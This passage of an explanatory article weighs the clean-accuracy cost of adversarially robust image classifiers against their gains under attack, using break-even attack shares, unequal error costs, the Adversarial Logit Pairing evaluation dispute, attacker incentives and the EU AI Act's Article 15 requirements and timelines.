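| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points | 14.0 points |
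| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points | 8.5 points |

The paper's results include the leading models, among them the MeanSparse network with an AutoAttack score of 75.28%, although one figure caption gives 64% as the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

The 17.5-point figure for CIFAR-100 is probably too high. Bunzel gives the most robust CIFAR-100 model a clean accuracy of 75.13%, 20.21 points below that of its related ordinary network. This implies that the ordinary network scores 95.34% on CIFAR-100, exactly the figure Bunzel uses for the same network on the much easier CIFAR-10. A similar network, WideResNet-28-10, scores 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The exact matches avoid this problem, but there are only ten.

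Other choices in the comparison make the accuracy gap between ordinary and robust models look smaller than it is. The models share architectures but not training data, and about a quarter of the robust CIFAR models used additional training images. The ordinary ImageNet models used an older training recipe, although better results are available for the same architectures.

Losing a few points of accuracy can mean many more mistakes. Half of the exactly matched ordinary networks for CIFAR-10 have an accuracy of 96% or more. A drop of 7.9 points from 96% raises the error rate from 4% to 11.9%, which nearly triples the number of mistakes on ordinary images.

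The loss in clean accuracy also varies widely between models. Among exact matches for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the smallest loss was 2.2 points and the largest 15.8. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024, though changes in architecture account for some of that rise.

Researchers disagree about whether improving worst-case performance must reduce average performance. Bunzel cites a theoretical analysis that finds the trade-off inherent, and later papers that argue that better definitions or training can reconcile the two goals. The data fit either view, since they show the loss in average performance shrinking but not disappearing. For now, a developer choosing a model has to decide whether better worst-case performance is worth that loss.

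### The break-even share of attacked inputs

The answer depends on how many inputs come from attackers. Suppose a standard model errs on 2% of clean inputs and 100% of attacked ones, while a robust model errs on 7% and 30%. If a share q of all inputs is attacked, their overall error rates are

standard model: (1 − q) × 2% + q × 100% = 2% + 98% × q

robust model: (1 − q) × 7% + q × 30% = 7% + 23% × q

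The two models make equally many mistakes when 75% × q = 5%, so q is 1/15, or about 6.7%. The robust model makes fewer mistakes than the standard one only when the share is higher than that.

| Share of inputs attacked | Standard model's error | Robust model's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 7.0% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| 5% | 6.9% | 8.2% |
| 6.7% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| 10% | 11.8% | 9.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 30% |

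The top row contains the models' ordinary risks and the bottom row their adversarial risks. Each row in between contains averages over a test distribution that includes an attacker some of the time.

In general, let L be the clean accuracy that the robust model gives up and G the accuracy it gains on attacked inputs. The break-even share is

q* = L / (L + G)

When G is much larger than L, halving the loss of clean accuracy roughly halves the break-even share. If the robust model in the example erred on 3% of clean inputs instead of 7%, the break-even share would fall from 6.7% to 1.4%.

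In RobustBench's CIFAR-10 results, the ordinary network has an accuracy of 94.78% on clean inputs and 0% under AutoAttack. The 2018 model from Mądry and colleagues has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% under attack, so it matches the ordinary network's overall accuracy when 14.8% of inputs are attacked. The current leader, with 93.68% and 73.71%, lowers this break-even share to 1.5%.

However, the second figure depends on a weak baseline. The leader is a much larger network trained on far more images, and an ordinary network with the same advantages would probably score above 94.78%. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's data is 99.5% accurate. If it also fails on every attacked image, the leader's break-even share against it is 7.3%.

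If a developer has no idea what q is, Wald's minimax rule favours the robust model, because its highest possible error is 30% and the standard model's is 100%. But a developer who is sure that attackers will send at most 5% of inputs should compare the models only over that range. The standard model's highest error is then 6.9% and the robust model's is 8.2%, so the same rule favours the standard model.

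In a passage that Gilmer and colleagues include, Goodfellow writes that in most cases it is probably too optimistic to assume that an attacker is never present and too pessimistic to assume that one always is. He recommends estimating the conditions of use instead.

### Unequal costs of error

The calculation so far treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a mistake on a clean input costs C and a mistake on an attacked one costs A, the robust model is better when the odds that an input is attacked exceed

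(C / A) × (L / G)

In the example, L / G is 5 / 70, or 1 to 14. If a successful attack does ten times as much damage as an ordinary mistake, the required odds fall to 1 to 140 and the break-even share to 0.7%. If an ordinary mistake does ten times as much damage as a successful attack, the break-even share rises to 42%.

False alarms can also do more or less harm than missed positives. Gilmer and colleagues point out that sending an important email to the spam folder is worse than letting a spam message through, and that designers of spam filters already account for this.

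For a detector of rare cases, this difference can determine which model to choose. The detector in the running example has a recall of 90%, a specificity of 95% and a recall of 18% under attack. Suppose a hardened version has a recall of 85%, a specificity of 92% and a recall of 60% under attack. If 100 of 10,000 cases are positive, the hardened version raises 297 more false alarms on the 9,900 negatives.

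In return, it catches more of the altered positives. If attackers alter a share t of the positives, the original misses 10 + 72t of them and the hardened version misses 15 + 25t, so the saving is 47t − 5. Here is how large t has to be for the hardened version to be worthwhile:

| Cost of a missed positive, in false alarms | Share of positives that attackers must alter |
|---|---|
| 1 | Never worthwhile |
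| 10 | 74% |
| 100 | 17% |

If a missed positive is no worse than a false alarm, the hardened version isn't worth using even if attackers target every positive. It prevents at most 42 misses and always adds 297 false alarms. Attackers here control at most 1% of inputs, but the defence makes the detector worse on the other 99%.

### How a weak attack spoils the calculation

The break-even share also depends on the measured accuracy under attack, which is too high if the attack was weak. The defence in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) shows how much this can matter. It trained ImageNet classifiers on both clean and attacked images, and added a penalty when the network gave the two versions of a picture different class scores.

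They tested the networks with attacks of at most ten steps that could change each pixel value by up to 16/255. Each attack was designed to make the network choose a particular wrong class. Accuracy under the strongest of these attacks was 27.9%, compared with 0.7% for ordinary training and 3.9% for their version of plain adversarial training. Accuracy on unaltered images fell slightly, to 72%.

Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a graph from this work that plots each model's performance against the share of attacked inputs. The defended model and an undefended one perform equally well when 7.1% of inputs are attacked. The defence gains 27.2 points under attack, so by the formula above it must lose about 2.1 points of clean accuracy.

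The graph also shows that plain adversarial training was never the best choice, although it had higher clean accuracy than the new defence and was more robust than the undefended model. It gained only 3.2 points under attack, so it could have been the best choice at some share of attacked inputs only if it had lost less than about a quarter of a point on clean images. A compromise between two models is therefore not necessarily useful when a moderate share of inputs is attacked.

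A few months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the defence again with the same limit on each pixel value. Accuracy dropped significantly when they raised the number of attack steps in the developers' evaluation code from 20 to 100. With up to 1,000 steps, it fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced the intended wrong class 98.6% of the time. When any wrong class counted as a success, accuracy was 0.1%.

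The defence mostly made the harmful changes slower to find. The attack needed more steps against the defended network than against an ordinary one, but it eventually reduced the accuracy of both to roughly 0%.

If the true gain under attack is 0.6 points and the clean loss is still 2.1, the break-even share of attacked inputs is 2.1 / 2.7, or 78%. If there is no gain, the defended model is never the better choice. An organization that expected attacks on 10% of inputs would have adopted the defence based on the original figures and rejected it based on the new ones.

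The two evaluations may have tested different networks. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye tested the models that the defence's developers had released. The developers acknowledged the result but said that the figures in the paper came from other, unreleased models. The 27.9% might therefore have been more accurate for those models, but the released ones offered almost no protection.

This kind of error nearly always favours the defended model. An undefended classifier already fails on almost every attacked input, so a stronger attack can barely lower its measured accuracy, while the defended model's accuracy can fall much further. In the earlier example, if a better attack raised the robust model's error on attacked inputs from 30% to 90%, the break-even share would rise from 6.7% to 33%. Before relying on the calculation, a developer can repeat it with a lower accuracy under attack to see whether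 the decision changes.

### Attackers respond to the choice

Unlike the share of photos taken at night, the share of attacked inputs depends partly on which model the developer chooses, because attackers prefer attacks they expect to gain from.

Suppose each attempt costs an attacker $5 and each success brings in $10. Every attempt succeeds against the standard model, so the attacker makes $5 per attempt. Only 30% succeed against the robust model, so the attacker loses $2 per attempt on average and has a reason to stop. If all attackers stop, the robust model's error is 7%. The standard model's error is 2% + 98% × q, where q is now the share of inputs that would be attacks if the standard model were used. The robust model therefore has the lower error once q exceeds 5.1%, down from the original threshold of 6.7%.

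If a successful attack brings in $100 instead, both models remain profitable targets. Attackers might send more inputs to the robust model to make up for their failures. Gilmer and colleagues note that companies often use imperfect malware detectors when attackers have little financial reason to evade them, such as against known malware from unsophisticated authors.

Past data on attacks can therefore mislead developers using either model. A developer with a standard model might see attacks on only 1% of inputs and conclude that a robust model isn't worth the loss of clean accuracy. If attackers then learn that attacks on the standard model always work, the share of inputs attacked might rise to 20%, and the model's error rate would be 21.6%. A developer with a robust model might also see few attacks, switch to the standard one to gain five points of clean accuracy, and then see the attacks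 return.

Attackers can also switch methods, and the robust model's 30% error rate applies only to the kind of input change it was tested against. An attacker who submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong needs about 50 tries on average against the standard model but only about 14 against the robust one, because the robust model makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

A developer can allow for these responses by estimating a separate share of attacks for each model and each likely method. These estimates will be rough, but a developer who uses one fixed share for both models is assuming that attackers will ignore the difference between them.

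### Requirements in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to consider both ordinary errors and attacks. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle.

The article deals with accidental and deliberate failures in separate paragraphs. Paragraph 4 requires a system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. Paragraph 5 requires, where appropriate, measures against attackers who design inputs to cause mistakes or tamper with training data. A test with harmless rewordings is relevant to paragraph 4 but provides little evidence about compliance with paragraph 5.

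The article doesn't state how accurate or robust a system must be, or how much accuracy a developer may give up for protection against attacks. Paragraph 3 requires the instructions for use to declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, but does not expressly require a figure for accuracy under attack. A buyer could therefore be given a clean accuracy of 93% without learning how the system performs under attack.

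Much depends on how performance is measured. Under paragraph 2, the Commission is to encourage others to develop measurement methods. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. identify shortcomings in the article's robustness and cybersecurity provisions. They aim to connect the article's legal terms with those of machine learning research so that standards and benchmarks can reflect both.

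These obligations do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The new dates depend on the type of system:

| High-risk systems | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed areas, such as employment, education and credit assessment | December 2, 2027 |
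| Systems covered through EU product safety law, such as those in medical devices and toys | August 2, 2028 |

Systems on the market before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Developers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design stays the same. The Commission may also limit how Article 15 applies to products whose own safety laws offer equivalent protection, and it has until August 2, 2027 to specify those cases.
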